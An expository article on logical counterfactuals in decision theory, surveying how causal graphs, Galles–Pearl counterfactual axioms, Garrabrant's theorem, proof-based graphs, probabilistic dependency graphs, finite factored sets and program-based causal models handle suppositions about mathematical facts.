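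One could equally well draw the arrow between the conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem in either direction. Drawing it from the conjecture to the theorem seems natural because the conjecture implies the theorem, but the same implication means that a counterexample to the theorem would refute the conjecture.

If arrows stand for implications, they can also form cycles. Mathematicians often prove that three statements are equivalent by showing that A implies B, B implies C and C implies A. A reasoner who knows all three implications can merge the statements into one node. Cycles that also pass through physical events shouldn't arise, because nothing physical can change a mathematical fact. The display on Mars is evidence about the digit, but the arrow runs from the digit to the display.

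Merging doesn't help when computations depend on each other's results. Arbital describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by simulating how its opponent would play against it, and cooperates if the simulated opponent does. Two FairBots would simulate each other forever. An improved version looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of this version find such proofs and cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own proofs. Their outputs are logically determined, but an acyclic graph can't contain arrows in both directions between them.

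Another worry is that arithmetic has infinitely many theorems, each of which implies infinitely many others. A reasoner could include only those that affect something it wants to know, as it does with physical events. But deciding where to stop is harder with theorems, because exact logical implications don't weaken with distance as noisy causal links do. Yudkowsky has conceded that Bayesian networks seem poorly suited to uncertainty about related mathematical statements. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he accepts that his theory doesn't fully explain how to build graphs in which some computations depend on others, or reason about others without simulating them.

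This gap matters less in the examples above, where the logical node has no parents. Intervening on such a node removes no arrows, so it gives the same probabilities as learning the node's value. An agent therefore calculates the same expected payoff of $990,000 whether it intervenes to set its procedure's output to "one box" or supposes it has learned that this is the output.

*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives an argument for intervening on the output instead of reasoning from it in this way. Suppose an agent always picks the option it calculates to be worth most, and its two options are worth 6 and 7. If it assumes that it picks the first, it can validly infer that the first is worth at least 7, which is false. An intervention prevents this inference by deleting the rule that connects the output to the calculated values. But this means the output has parents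 in the graph, which are also results of calculations. To know what to delete and what to keep, the agent needs the right arrows between mathematical facts, and Yudkowsky's theory has no general method for drawing them.

### Setting a mathematical fact

Nobody can set a digit of pi, and if the digit is really a 3, anything follows from supposing that it's a 7. If we set the digit to 7 in the network for the two calculators, we still get the sensible answer that both displays show a 7 and everything else stays the same. We get that answer only because the person who drew the graph left out the rest of arithmetic.

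Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of functional decision theory compared with causal decision theory is that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent doesn't have to answer every such question, only ones like how a predictor's prediction would change if the agent's procedure gave a different output.

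The comparison with mathematicians is only partly reassuring. A mathematician can suppose that the twin prime conjecture is false because, for all they know, it may be. An undecided agent is in a similar position, because it doesn't yet know which outputs of its own procedure are impossible. But an agent that can easily foresee its choice has to suppose something it believes is false when it considers the alternatives. Yudkowsky answers that the agent doesn't know its choice as a logical fact as long as it admits any chance that further thought will change its mind. This answer applies to choices the agent has yet to make, but not to what would have happened if a finished calculation had come out differently.

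Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an agent that tries to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if it used a different decision procedure. This doesn't work in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has modelled the agent's actual procedure. The agent would have to imagine the predictor making her prediction as if the actual procedure behaved like the alternative, which is impossible in the same way.

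A physical change can sometimes stand in for setting a mathematical fact. If an engineer reprograms both calculators to find another digit of pi, both displays may change, but only because she has changed which digit they compute. The original digit stays the same. In some cases no single physical change is possible, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently.

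Soares and Fallenstein have tried to formalize the theory in two ways, with graphical models and with proof search. Formalizing it would also require settling whether logical counterfactuals obey the same laws as causal ones.

### Links without a direction

The philosopher Roland Poellinger repairs the graph without using a logical node. He keeps arrows for causes and adds undirected links for stable connections that aren't causal. In Newcomb's problem, one such link joins the agent's choice to the prediction. Intervening on the choice removes the arrows into it but leaves the link in place, so the choice still carries information about the prediction and the contents of box B. The agent should therefore take only box B.

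A similar link could join the displays on Mars and Venus, so that mathematical facts would not have to appear among the causes of physical events. This should appeal to the commenter who wanted to compare processes directly. But if every pair of calculators needs its own link, ten calculators need 45 links, whereas a logical node needs only ten arrows.

A reasoner who uses such links also needs to know when they still hold after an intervention. When the astronaut sticks a paper 7 over the display on Mars, the reasoner must not infer that the display on Venus has changed too. But when the agent chooses one box, the reasoner must infer that the prediction matches the choice. A graph with a logical node distinguishes the two cases, because the astronaut intervenes on a display and the agent intervenes on the logical node.

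## Whether logical counterfactuals obey the laws of causal ones

Functional decision theory relies on claims about what would happen if a computation had a different output. Nobody has a satisfactory theory of such claims, but we can still ask whether they would obey the same laws as claims about interventions. If they wouldn't, even the most carefully drawn causal graph with logical nodes could give wrong answers about mathematics.

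### Three laws

David Galles and Judea Pearl studied the laws of causal counterfactuals in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998). In their models, each variable is a fixed function of other variables and of background factors. Write Y(x) for the value Y would have if someone set X to x and the background factors stayed the same. Write Y(x, w) for its value if someone set X to x and W to w. The laws are:

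- Effectiveness: X(x) = x. If the gardener sets the sprinkler to "on", it is on.
- Composition: if W(x) = w, then Y(x, w) = Y(x). Suppose switching on the sprinkler would wet the pavement. If the gardener switches it on and also makes sure by hand that the pavement is wet, the pavement will be exactly as slippery as if she had only switched on the sprinkler.
- Reversibility: if Y(x, w) = y and W(x, y) = w, then Y(x) = y.

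Reversibility is a law about feedback. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours, and each waters the garden in the evening exactly when the other does. Making either one water would make the other water too, so reversibility requires that both water without any intervention. But they might both stay indoors, which is just as stable, so the equations have two solutions and the law fails. Halpern (2018), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, explains that the law always holds if the equations have exactly one solution under every intervention.

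In an acyclic graph, reversibility follows from composition. If no path along the arrows leads from Y to W, setting Y makes no difference to W, so W(x) = W(x, y) = w. Composition then gives Y(x) = Y(x, w) = y. If there is a path from Y to W, there can't be one from W to Y, so setting W makes no difference to Y, and Y(x) = Y(x, w) = y. So if logical counterfactuals violate reversibility, no acyclic causal model can represent them.

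The philosopher David Lewis's older theory of counterfactuals doesn't use graphs. It says that "if A were true, B would be true" holds when, among the possible worlds where A is true, B is true in those closest to the actual world. Effectiveness and composition hold on this theory too, but reversibility can fail. In a version of Halpern's example, the garden gate is shut and Ann and Bob are outside. In the closest world with the gate open, neither comes in. In the next closest, both do, and all other worlds with the gate open are further away. So if the gate were open and Ann were inside, Bob would be inside, and if the gate were open and Bob were inside, Ann would be. Reversibility would then require both to be inside if the gate were open, but in the closest such world neither is.

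### Reading "if" as "provably implies"

At a decision theory workshop in May 2015, one participant suggested using these laws to check proposed definitions of logical counterfactuals. The definition under test counted "if x, then y" as true when Peano arithmetic proves that x implies y. With □ for "Peano arithmetic proves that", the laws become:

- Effectiveness: □(x → x).
- Composition: if □(x → w), then □((x and w) → y) holds exactly when □(x → y) does.
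- Reversibility: if □((x and w) → y) and □((x and y) → w), then □(x → y).

Effectiveness holds trivially. Composition holds because, if x provably implies w, then "x and w" is provably equivalent to x. Reversibility can fail, because its two premises prove only that, given x, the statements w and y are either both true or both false. Both might be false, so it doesn't follow that x implies y.

For a real failure, let x be "0 = 0" and let y be Kurt Gödel's sentence, which is true exactly when Peano arithmetic cannot prove it. Let w be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic proves that y and w are equivalent, but if it is consistent, it proves neither. Each therefore follows from "0 = 0" together with the other, but not from "0 = 0" alone.

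According to the analysis from the workshop, reversibility holds if and only if □((x → y) or (x → w)), which means that x provably implies that at least one of y and w is true. The "if" half is right, because if x provably implies this and also that y and w are both true or both false, then x provably implies y.

The "only if" half is wrong. Let x still be "0 = 0", let y be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and let w be "Peano arithmetic with y as an extra axiom is consistent". Since w implies y, a proof of "y or w" would give a proof of y, which Gödel's theorem rules out, so the condition fails. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that y implies w either, by the same theorem applied to the stronger system. The premises of reversibility therefore aren't met, and the law holds vacuously. The mistake was to treat "Peano arithmetic proves that A implies B" as equivalent to "if Peano arithmetic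 proves A, it proves B". The second statement can be true only because A has no proof.

One response to the analysis was that losing reversibility might be good, since a causal loop can have several stable states, as Ann and Bob's does. One can usually remove a causal loop by giving each variable a date, so that what Ann does today depends on what Bob did yesterday. This doesn't work for theorems because they have no dates, and two equivalent statements may really depend on each other.

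A worse problem is that the definition can give Y(x) no value or more than one, which the three laws don't rule out. In a causal model with a unique solution, Y(x) always has exactly one value. Halpern lists this as two separate laws, one requiring at least one value and the other at most one, and the provability reading breaks both. "0 = 0" provably implies neither Gödel's sentence nor its negation. And if the distant digit of pi is a 3, Peano arithmetic proves both that if it is a 7 then it is odd and that if it is a 7 then it is even. The three original laws hold for any x that the axioms refute, because every implication in them is then provable. An agent that is going to take one box in Newcomb's problem needs to know what would happen if its procedure's output were "two boxes", and the definition is useless for this if the axioms refute that supposition.

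### Garrabrant's theorem

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* considers all rules for logical counterfactuals. It defines a world as any set of sentences of arithmetic, even an inconsistent one. The actual world is the set of true sentences. A rule C assigns to each sentence φ a world C(φ), which is the world we would get by supposing φ. C(φ) must contain φ, and if φ is true, C(φ) must be the actual world.

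Garrabrant proves that three properties of such a rule are equivalent:

- It picks the best world. There is some ordering of worlds in which C(φ) ranks above every other world that contains φ.
- It fits an acyclic graph. Each sentence has a node, and sentences with the same node lead to the same world. If supposing φ changes whether ψ is true, a chain of changed sentences leads along the arrows from φ's node to ψ's.
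- It has no nontrivial cycle. A cycle is a list of sentences in which φ1 is in C(φ2), φ2 is in C(φ3) and so on, with the last sentence in C(φ1). It is trivial if all the sentences lead to the same world.

An ordering can be turned into a graph with one node for each world that the rule ever picks. Each sentence φ goes at the node for C(φ). Arrows run from every other node to the actual world and, among the remaining worlds, from each lower-ranked one to each higher-ranked one. (Garrabrant first turns the ordering into numerical scores, so that any two of these worlds are comparable.) These arrows can't form a cycle. If supposing φ makes a true sentence ψ false, then ψ is at the actual world's node, and an arrow leads there from φ's node. If supposing φ makes a false sentence ψ true, then C(φ) contains ψ. C(ψ) is the best world containing ψ, so it is either C(φ) itself or a higher-ranked world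 with an arrow from C(φ).

An acyclic graph allows only trivial cycles of sentences. In any such cycle, supposing a sentence makes the one before it in the list true. If one of the sentences is already true, supposing it leaves the actual world unchanged, so the sentence before it is also true. Repeating this step around the list shows that all of them are true and the cycle is trivial. If all of them are false, each supposition changes the truth of the sentence before it, so the graph's arrows lead all the way round. In an acyclic graph this can happen only if the sentences share a node, and then supposing any of them leads to the same world.

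Finally, if there is no nontrivial cycle, then for every φ we can rank C(φ) above every other world that contains φ. These rankings form an ordering unless they run in a circle, and such a circle would be a nontrivial cycle.

### What one cycle would refute

Suppose someone found even one nontrivial cycle, in which supposing either of two false sentences clearly makes the other true, but the two suppositions lead to different worlds. Then no acyclic graph could give the right logical counterfactuals, and neither could any rule that chooses the best or most similar world.

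Checking reversibility wouldn't be enough to exclude cycles. Halpern describes a model that we can picture as three lamps, all off:

- Lamp 1 is on exactly when lamp 3 is on and lamp 2 is off.
- Lamp 2 is on exactly when lamp 1 is on and lamp 3 is off.
- Lamp 3 is on exactly when lamp 2 is on and lamp 1 is off.

Forcing lamp 1 on turns on lamp 2 but not lamp 3. Forcing lamp 2 on turns on lamp 3 but not lamp 1, and forcing lamp 3 on turns on lamp 1 but not lamp 2. The equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, so the model obeys all three laws. But no ordering of worlds by closeness fits it. If lamp 1 is on in the closest world where at least one lamp is on, then that world is also the closest one with lamp 1 on, so lamp 2 is on and lamp 3 is off. But then it is also the closest world with lamp 2 on, so lamp 3 must be on, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies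 to the other two lamps. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that behaves like this and doubts that such models are good models of causality.

Garrabrant left open whether the correct logical counterfactuals contain a nontrivial cycle, and nobody seems to have published a convincing one. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture show how hard it would be to settle a case. Mathematicians have proved both. If Fermat's theorem were false, the conjecture would be false, since the conjecture implies the theorem. One might also say that if the conjecture were false, the theorem would be false, because the known proof relies on part of the conjecture. This would be a nontrivial cycle if the two suppositions led to worlds that differed in some other way. But a critic could reply that the conjecture might have failed for some elliptic curve unrelated to Fermat's equation.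 Neither side can appeal to an experiment, and a commenter on Garrabrant's post suggests that the answer depends entirely on which requirements one imposes.

The absence of cycles would not show that logical counterfactuals obey all the laws of causal ones. The example with the garden gate comes from an ordering of worlds, so by Garrabrant's theorem it fits an acyclic graph. Yet it breaks reversibility, which holds in every acyclic causal model. This can happen because Garrabrant's graph gives "the gate is open and Ann is inside" its own node, and nothing requires the consequences of this sentence to fit with the consequences of its two parts. A causal graph works out the effects of setting two variables from the same mechanisms that it uses for one.

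Garrabrant also tried a version for reasoners who assign probabilities to sentences instead of knowing which are true. In that version, a rule that fits an acyclic graph still picks the best world under some ordering, but he could no longer prove the converse.

### Taking the arrows from proofs

Even if some acyclic graph fits, the theorem doesn't help anyone find it. Proofs might supply the arrows, since they lead from axioms to theorems. A commenter on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* considers a program that derives theorems one after another. We could draw an arrow to each theorem from the statements used in its first proof. The graph would have no cycles, since each theorem is derived after its premises. To suppose that a theorem is false, we would change only that theorem and its descendants.

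The commenter sees several problems with this idea. One is that the graph contains only theorems, so it leaves out false statements that would become true in the counterfactual. Another is that the graph can miss obvious consequences. Suppose the program proves that the square of every even number is divisible by 4, and then deduces that 1,000² is. If 1,000² weren't divisible by 4, the general statement would be false. But the arrow runs from the general statement to the one about 1,000², so changing the latter leaves the general statement true.

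One could instead add the false supposition to the axioms and let the program run. At some point it will derive a contradiction, A and "not A", and after that it can derive any statement B in two steps. It gets "A or B" from A, and then B from "A or B" and "not A". Sensible consequences then differ from nonsense only in how soon the program happens to find them.

Another difficulty is that most rules of inference need more than one premise. For example, B follows from A together with "A implies B". If we draw an arrow to B from each premise, the graph looks the same as if each premise proved B on its own. But if we suppose that A is false, B loses its support when it needs both premises, and keeps it when the other premise is enough. A hypergraph would distinguish the two cases, because one of its arrows can start from several statements.

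Donald Hobson's *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* avoids the problem by reformulating logic so that every step has one premise. Each rule replaces a statement, or part of one, with something equivalent. For example, "p" can become "p and p", and ⊤, which is always true, can become "p or not p". To prove "(p or not p) and (q or not q)", one can go from ⊤ to "⊤ and ⊤" and then replace each ⊤. Hobson describes proving a theorem in this system as finding a path through an infinitely large maze.

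Bunthut uses this maze in *Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*. Blocking a single statement in the maze achieves little, because proofs can go round it, for instance by using "not not p" in place of p. Bunthut therefore starts from a conclusion e and chooses a cut, a minimal set of statements that every path from ⊤ to e has to pass through. Bunthut then replaces some statements in the cut with their negations and blocks the steps that lead into the cut from the axioms' side. If the altered statements lead to e without leading to a contradiction, e would be true if they held. If they lead to "not e", e would be false.

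The method depends on each step having only one premise, because everything beyond the cut then follows from something in the cut. If a step could have several premises, it might combine the altered statement "the digit is a 7" with a truth from the other side of the cut, such as "the digit is a 3". Bunthut isn't sure the two sides could be kept apart. So although a hypergraph, which one reader suggested, would represent the inferences correctly, it might not solve the problem.

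Bunthut says the construction isn't workable yet, because it deals with suppositions about a whole set of statements and there is no method for choosing the set when someone asks about just one. Bunthut thinks the approach could, if it succeeded, explain why logical inductors that have run only briefly often give sensible answers about false suppositions. The inductor may find a short proof from the supposition to its consequence before it finds a longer one that settles the matter from the axioms.

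All these proposals are meant to keep a change local. Covering the pavement in a garden affects only what lies downstream of its wetness. *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* considers a graph with an arrow from each statement to everything one can validly infer from it, and notes that changing one statement would affect arbitrarily many others.

### Models in which 4373 is not prime

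Researchers who study mathematical explanation take the more modest approach of writing down a small causal model of a few mathematical facts and letting the facts vary. *Mathematical Explanations* (Halpern, 2024) asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. A good answer is that 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. By a theorem of Fermat's, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves that remainder.

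Under Halpern's definition, an explanation normally has to tell an agent something it doesn't know, and an agent knows whatever is true in all the causal models it considers possible. If mathematical facts were true in all these models, they could never explain anything. Halpern therefore allows models in which 4373 is not prime. Logicians have long used "impossible possible worlds" of this kind to describe someone who doesn't know whether a 200-digit number is prime.

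Suppose the agent knows Fermat's theorem and knows that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but doesn't know whether 4373 is prime or what would follow if it weren't. Both 25 and 33 are non-primes with remainder 1, but 25 is 9 + 16 and 33 is not a sum of two squares. Halpern gives the agent two models, one in which a non-prime 4373 would be a sum of two squares and one in which it wouldn't. In each model, 4373 may or may not be prime, so the agent considers four situations possible. In all four, setting 4373 to be prime with remainder 1 makes it a sum of two squares. If it is prime and someone changes the remainder, it is no longer a sum of two squares. Being prime and having remainder 1 therefore together count as an explanation of why 4373 is a sum of two squares.

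The equation 4373 = 62² + 23² is a worse explanation under this definition. In some of the situations the agent considers, the equation isn't a cause, because 4373 would be a sum of two squares even if the equation were false. Halpern counts it as a partial explanation.

Halpern's causal models are acyclic, so they obey all three of Galles and Pearl's laws. But they do so because Halpern wrote the equations that way and left out nearly all of arithmetic. If 4373 weren't prime, it would be divisible by 2, or by 3, or by 5, and so on, but the models have no variables for its factors. Adding them wouldn't be enough, because an intervention can't set "A or B" without choosing between A and B. The models therefore give a plausible picture of a bounded reasoner who has only a few facts in mind, but they provide little evidence about whether counterfactuals about arithmetic as a whole obey the laws.

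### How much arithmetic to hold fixed

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) also uses structural equations, this time to explain physical facts by mathematical ones. It describes three steps in evaluating any counterfactual: we decide which facts to hold fixed, change the fact in question, and follow the effects through everything we haven't held fixed.

It is easy to hold too much fixed when reasoning about mathematical counterfactuals. Someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 normally means that it isn't 12. If we still hold fixed that 5 + 7 is 12, then 12 would be 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. For any numbers m and n, m × 0 = n × 0, so m × 1 = n × 1, and all numbers would be equal. Baron and colleagues compare this to arguing that if John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, the blue jacket would have been green, so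 blue would be green.

Their main example concerns North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. Ecological constraints keep the cicadas' life cycle between 12 and 18 years, and their predators also have regular cycles. A 14-year cicada would overlap with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but a 13-year cicada overlaps only with those on cycles of 1 or 13 years. The fact that 13 is prime therefore partly explains the cicadas' life cycle.

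We can imagine that 2 × 6 is 13. If multiplying by 2 still means adding a number to itself, then 6 + 6 must also be 13, so addition changes too. We could instead keep addition and give up the rule that 2 × 6 is 6 + 6. Both arithmetics are impossible, and different statements hold in each. A causal graph determines what else changes by listing separate mechanisms, but arithmetic has no agreed list of them.

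Baron and colleagues accept that it may be unclear what to give up, but say that ordinary counterfactuals require the same kind of decision and that the right choice depends on context. This is reasonable for explanations, where the person asking can say what they have in mind. It is less satisfactory for an agent deciding whether to take one box or two, since its choice could depend on what it holds fixed.

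Baron and colleagues also answer two doubts about whether such suppositions make sense. The first is that we can't even entertain an impossibility. They reply much as Yudkowsky and Soares did, but use Goldbach's conjecture instead of the twin prime conjecture. The second comes from people who suspect that when we suppose 17 isn't prime, we only imagine using the word "17" for a different number. Baron and colleagues point out that people who wonder what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were false are thinking about the hypothesis, not about what its name refers to.

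These replies make it plausible that mathematical suppositions are meaningful, but they don't show which counterfactuals based on them are true. Baron and colleagues say that they assume the counterfactuals in their examples are true and look for a procedure that gives this result. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), by the same three philosophers, extends the approach to cases where one mathematical fact explains another. Deciding what to hold fixed should be harder in these cases, since both facts belong to the same closely connected system.

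*Mathematical Causation* goes further and argues that mathematical constraints are causes, because they have the same structure as causation and behave the same way under interventions. That argument is only as strong as the reasons for choosing the interventions it relies on. For example, someone who supposes that 2 × 6 = 13 has to decide whether the change spreads to addition.

It may also be a mistake to look for interventions in logical counterfactuals. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, treat interventions as a separate concept and give axioms for counterfactuals that don't require them. They assign joint probabilities to what happens in several worlds. A reasoner could then say how likely it is that a calculator displays a 3 in the actual world and a 7 in a world where the digit of pi is a 7, without supposing that anyone can set that digit. But someone still has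 to choose the joint probabilities, including how likely it is that the neighbouring digits stay the same.

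## Representations other than a causal graph

A causal graph with its conditional probabilities filled in requires a reasoner to have one joint distribution over a fixed list of variables. Bounded reasoners often have beliefs that don't fit any joint distribution, and they keep thinking of new variables. Each of the four alternatives below relaxes part of this requirement.

### Tables that disagree

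In a Bayesian network, each variable has exactly one probability table. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) attaches the tables to the arrows instead. An arrow from X to Y carries a table of probabilities for Y given X, and an arrow with nothing at its tail carries unconditional probabilities. Several arrows can point at the same variable, and their tables may disagree. Each arrow has a weight β, which measures how much the modeller trusts its table.

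In one of their examples, a traveller called Grok assigns probability 0.95 to guns being illegal in the district she is visiting, and 0.1 to something called a floomp being illegal. She then begins to suspect that "floomp" is another word for gun, and assigns probability 0.92 to the two having the same legal status. These opinions conflict, because the last two imply that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, rather than 0.95. To keep a Bayesian network, Grok would have to discard or change something at once. In a dependency graph, she can add an arrow for the new belief and leave the others as they are. If she later learns that a floomp is a kind of hat, she can delete the arrow and recover her old beliefs.

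To measure a conflict, Richardson and Halpern compare the tables with a candidate joint distribution μ:

incompatibility of μ = the sum over arrows X → Y of β × the average over x of D(μ(Y | x), p(Y | x))

Here p is the arrow's table, and the average uses the probabilities that μ gives to the values of X. D(μ, p) is the relative entropy, the sum over y of μ(y) × log₂ [μ(y) / p(y)]. It is the number of extra bits per observation needed to record data from μ with a code designed for p. The graph's inconsistency is the incompatibility of the best-fitting μ.

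Suppose one friend tells the gardener that the chance of rain is 90%, another tells her it is 50%, and she adopts both opinions. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, gives a formula for two tables p and q with weights r and s:

inconsistency = −(r + s) × log₂ of the sum over x of [p(x)^r × q(x)^s]^(1/(r + s))

If both weights are 1, the sum is √(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.894, so the inconsistency is 0.32 bits. The best-fitting distribution gives rain a probability of 75%, higher than the plain average of 70%, because the method averages log odds, and odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 combine to 3 to 1. If she gives the first friend a weight of 3, the probability rises to 84% and the inconsistency to 0.44 bits. If she trusts the first friend absolutely, the probability is 90% and the inconsistency is 0.53 bits. Richardson proves that adding a table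 or raising a weight never lowers the inconsistency.

With weights of 1, Grok's conflict about guns scores 1.48 bits. In another example, her mother says that 15% of people who use tanning beds get cancer, but the figure in a study is 10%. For someone who uses a tanning bed, this conflict scores less than 0.01 bits.

Many distributions can match the same consistent tables, so Richardson and Halpern add a small second penalty, which is larger when the distribution contains correlations that the arrows don't account for. The combined score picks out a single distribution. If the tables come from a Bayesian network, that distribution is the network's, so dependency graphs include Bayesian networks as a special case.

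Dependency graphs are also easier to extend. Suppose a network gives the probability of cancer for each combination of smoking and exposure to second-hand smoke, which takes four rows. If the modeller adds tanning beds as a third parent, she needs eight rows and has to decide how tanning and smoking interact. In a dependency graph, she can add one arrow with the study's two numbers.

The weights don't show whether sources based their opinions on the same evidence. If two sources both put the chance of rain at 70%, the dependency graph also gives 70%, whereas multiplying the tables together, as some other graphical models do, gives about 84%. The 70% answer is right if both sources read the same forecast, and the 84% answer is right if each started at 50% and saw independent evidence.

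An observation also creates a conflict. In the garden with the rain sensor, the sprinkler runs on 25% of days. Seeing it on adds a table that gives probability 1 to its being on, which creates −log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits of inconsistency. The best-fitting distribution is the ordinary conditional one, with a 20% chance of rain. To represent the gardener switching the sprinkler on herself, one could add the same table and delete the sensor's arrow, which gives a 50% chance of rain. But this works only if the modeller knows which arrows stand for mechanisms. Grok's graph can have arrows in both directions between guns and floomps, and each represents a guess about what a word means rather than a mechanism.

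### Repairing one conflict at a time

Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, turn this measure into a method for revising beliefs. (Richardson is one of the colleagues.) Each round has three steps:

1. Choose which arrows to attend to, and which tables may change.
2. Calculate the inconsistency of the arrows under attention.
3. Adjust the changeable tables in whatever direction reduces that inconsistency fastest.

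The gardener who was interrupted while updating on the rain has wet pavement at 91%, slippery pavement still at 25%, and an unchanged table for slipperiness (75% if wet, 1% if dry). With equal weights, the conflict among her opinions scores 0.30 bits. If she can change only the probability of slippery pavement, the repair raises it to 68% and removes the conflict. If she can change only the probability of wet pavement, the repair lowers it to 32%, which also removes the conflict but discards what she learned from the rain.

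A repair can also cause a conflict elsewhere. Suppose the gardener had earlier worked out that the postman had a 5% chance of falling, since he falls on 20% of slippery days. Now that she puts the chance of slippery pavement at 68%, his chance of falling should be about 14%, but she wasn't attending to the postman, so her estimate is still 5%.

Other conflicts escape a reasoner who considers only a few opinions at a time. Suppose the gardener thinks that her path and her neighbour's are in the same state, both wet or both dry, on 90% of days. She thinks the same of her neighbour's path and the church's, but also thinks that her own path and the church's differ on 90% of days. Any two of these opinions are consistent, so she will never find a conflict to repair if she considers only two at a time. But the three together are inconsistent, because her path can differ from the church's only when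 one of the other pairs differs, which happens on at most 20% of days.

Samiei and colleagues accept that the method may fail in both ways, and they don't yet know under what conditions it converges. They tested it on four random graphs with four to seven variables. Inconsistency fell in every graph, whether they attended to all the arrows or only some. Attending each time to the arrows around one randomly chosen variable changed the overall distribution the most. This change matters because low inconsistency alone doesn't show that the method works well, since a reasoner could remove every conflict by making all its tables uniform.

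A probabilistic dependency graph tolerates conflict, but calculating its degree of inconsistency is NP-hard. *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2023) shows that even a close enough approximation could be used to count the solutions to a satisfiability problem. The paper also connects the calculation to ordinary inference, which is tractable when the treewidth is small. Considering only part of the graph takes less computation, but it underestimates the inconsistency.

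The graph also measures conflicts only between tables the reasoner has written down. If "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is odd" have separate tables and no arrow joins them, the score is zero, even if the tables make a 7 more likely than an odd digit. The conflict appears once the reasoner adds the implication that a 7 is odd. Dependency graphs therefore don't help a reasoner notice a contradiction, though they are suited to representing one that the reasoner has noticed but not resolved.

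### Time order from a set of possibilities

Scott Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets in 2021. They still assume coherent probabilities but don't require a fixed list of variables. They start with a finite set of possibilities, and a variable is any way of dividing that set into groups. Factoring the set means choosing some variables, called factors, so that every combination of their values picks out exactly one possibility.

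Garrabrant's simplest example has two yes-or-no variables, giving four possibilities. We can think of the variables as X, what one person says, and Y, what a second person says when trying to repeat it. Let V be whether the two match. Any two of X, Y and V can serve as the factors, because together they determine what both people said.

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. If the factors are X and V, they are orthogonal, and both come before Y because Y's history contains both. If the factors are instead X and Y, they are orthogonal and both come before V.

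Data can help to choose between these. Garrabrant proves that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every distribution that makes the factors independent. Suppose the first person says "yes" 80% of the time and the second repeats the message correctly 90% of the time, whatever it is:

| First person | Second person | Match? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.72 |
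| Yes | No | No | 0.08 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.18 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.02 |

X and Y are correlated, and the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit that correlation equally well. But V, which is whether the two people match, is independent of X and not of Y. They match 97% of the time when the second person says "yes" and 69% of the time when the second says "no". If we assume that every independence in the data reflects orthogonality, as faithfulness does for graphs, then the histories of X and V share no factors. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in the history of X must be in the history of Y or of V. None is in the history of V, so all are in the history of Y. By the same argument, the history of Y also contains the history of V, so X comes before Y.

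This argument still works if there are hidden factors that the four possibilities don't show, so it doesn't assume that all common causes are known. Its advance over causal graphs is limited, because someone who thought of adding V to the graph would find that X and V are independent and that both are correlated with Y, which is the pattern of a collider at Y. Factored sets add a reason to consider V, and a definition of time order that still works when some variables are functions of others. Schenone's theorem excludes such variables.

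The method depends on exact independences. If the first person said "yes" exactly half the time, Y would also be independent of V, and no factored set would match all the independences in the data. The method also has a great many variables to check, because each way of dividing the possibilities into groups is a variable. There are 15 ways to divide the four possibilities above, and about 10 billion ways to divide the sixteen combinations of rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness.

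Factored sets are not much help with interventions either. If a factor changes, we can leave the other factors alone and work out the rest. But suppose the second person correctly repeated "yes", and we ask what would have happened if they had said "no". We could change either what the first person said or whether the two matched, and the factorisation doesn't tell us which to change. In the causal graph, setting Y leaves X as it was.

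A bounded reasoner also has to write down the set of possibilities. If two long programs always give the same yes-or-no output, only two combinations of outputs are possible, but a reasoner who hasn't noticed this will list four. The theory handles deterministic relations the reasoner knows about, which is different from handling logical uncertainty.

### Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

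A structural causal model is a set of equations, and an intervention replaces some of them, which gives a new set to solve. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* instead uses a program that starts with some values for its variables and changes them step by step until it halts. An intervention sets a variable at the start and prevents every later instruction from changing it.

In his main example, Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, but not if the other were already helping. All the variables start as "no", and the program has four steps:

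1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam isn't going to help, Bea decides to help.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea isn't going to help, Cam decides to help.
3. Bea goes if she has decided to.
4. Cam goes if he has decided to.

If we set only "Alf is in trouble" to "yes", both neighbours decide to help before either has set off, so both go. If we also hold "Bea goes" at "yes" from the start, Cam sees her going at step 2 and stays home.

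This breaks composition, one of Galles and Pearl's laws for causal counterfactuals. If Alf's trouble would lead Bea to go, then also making her go should change nothing. Composition also holds in Lewis's theory of closest worlds, so the program fits neither account.

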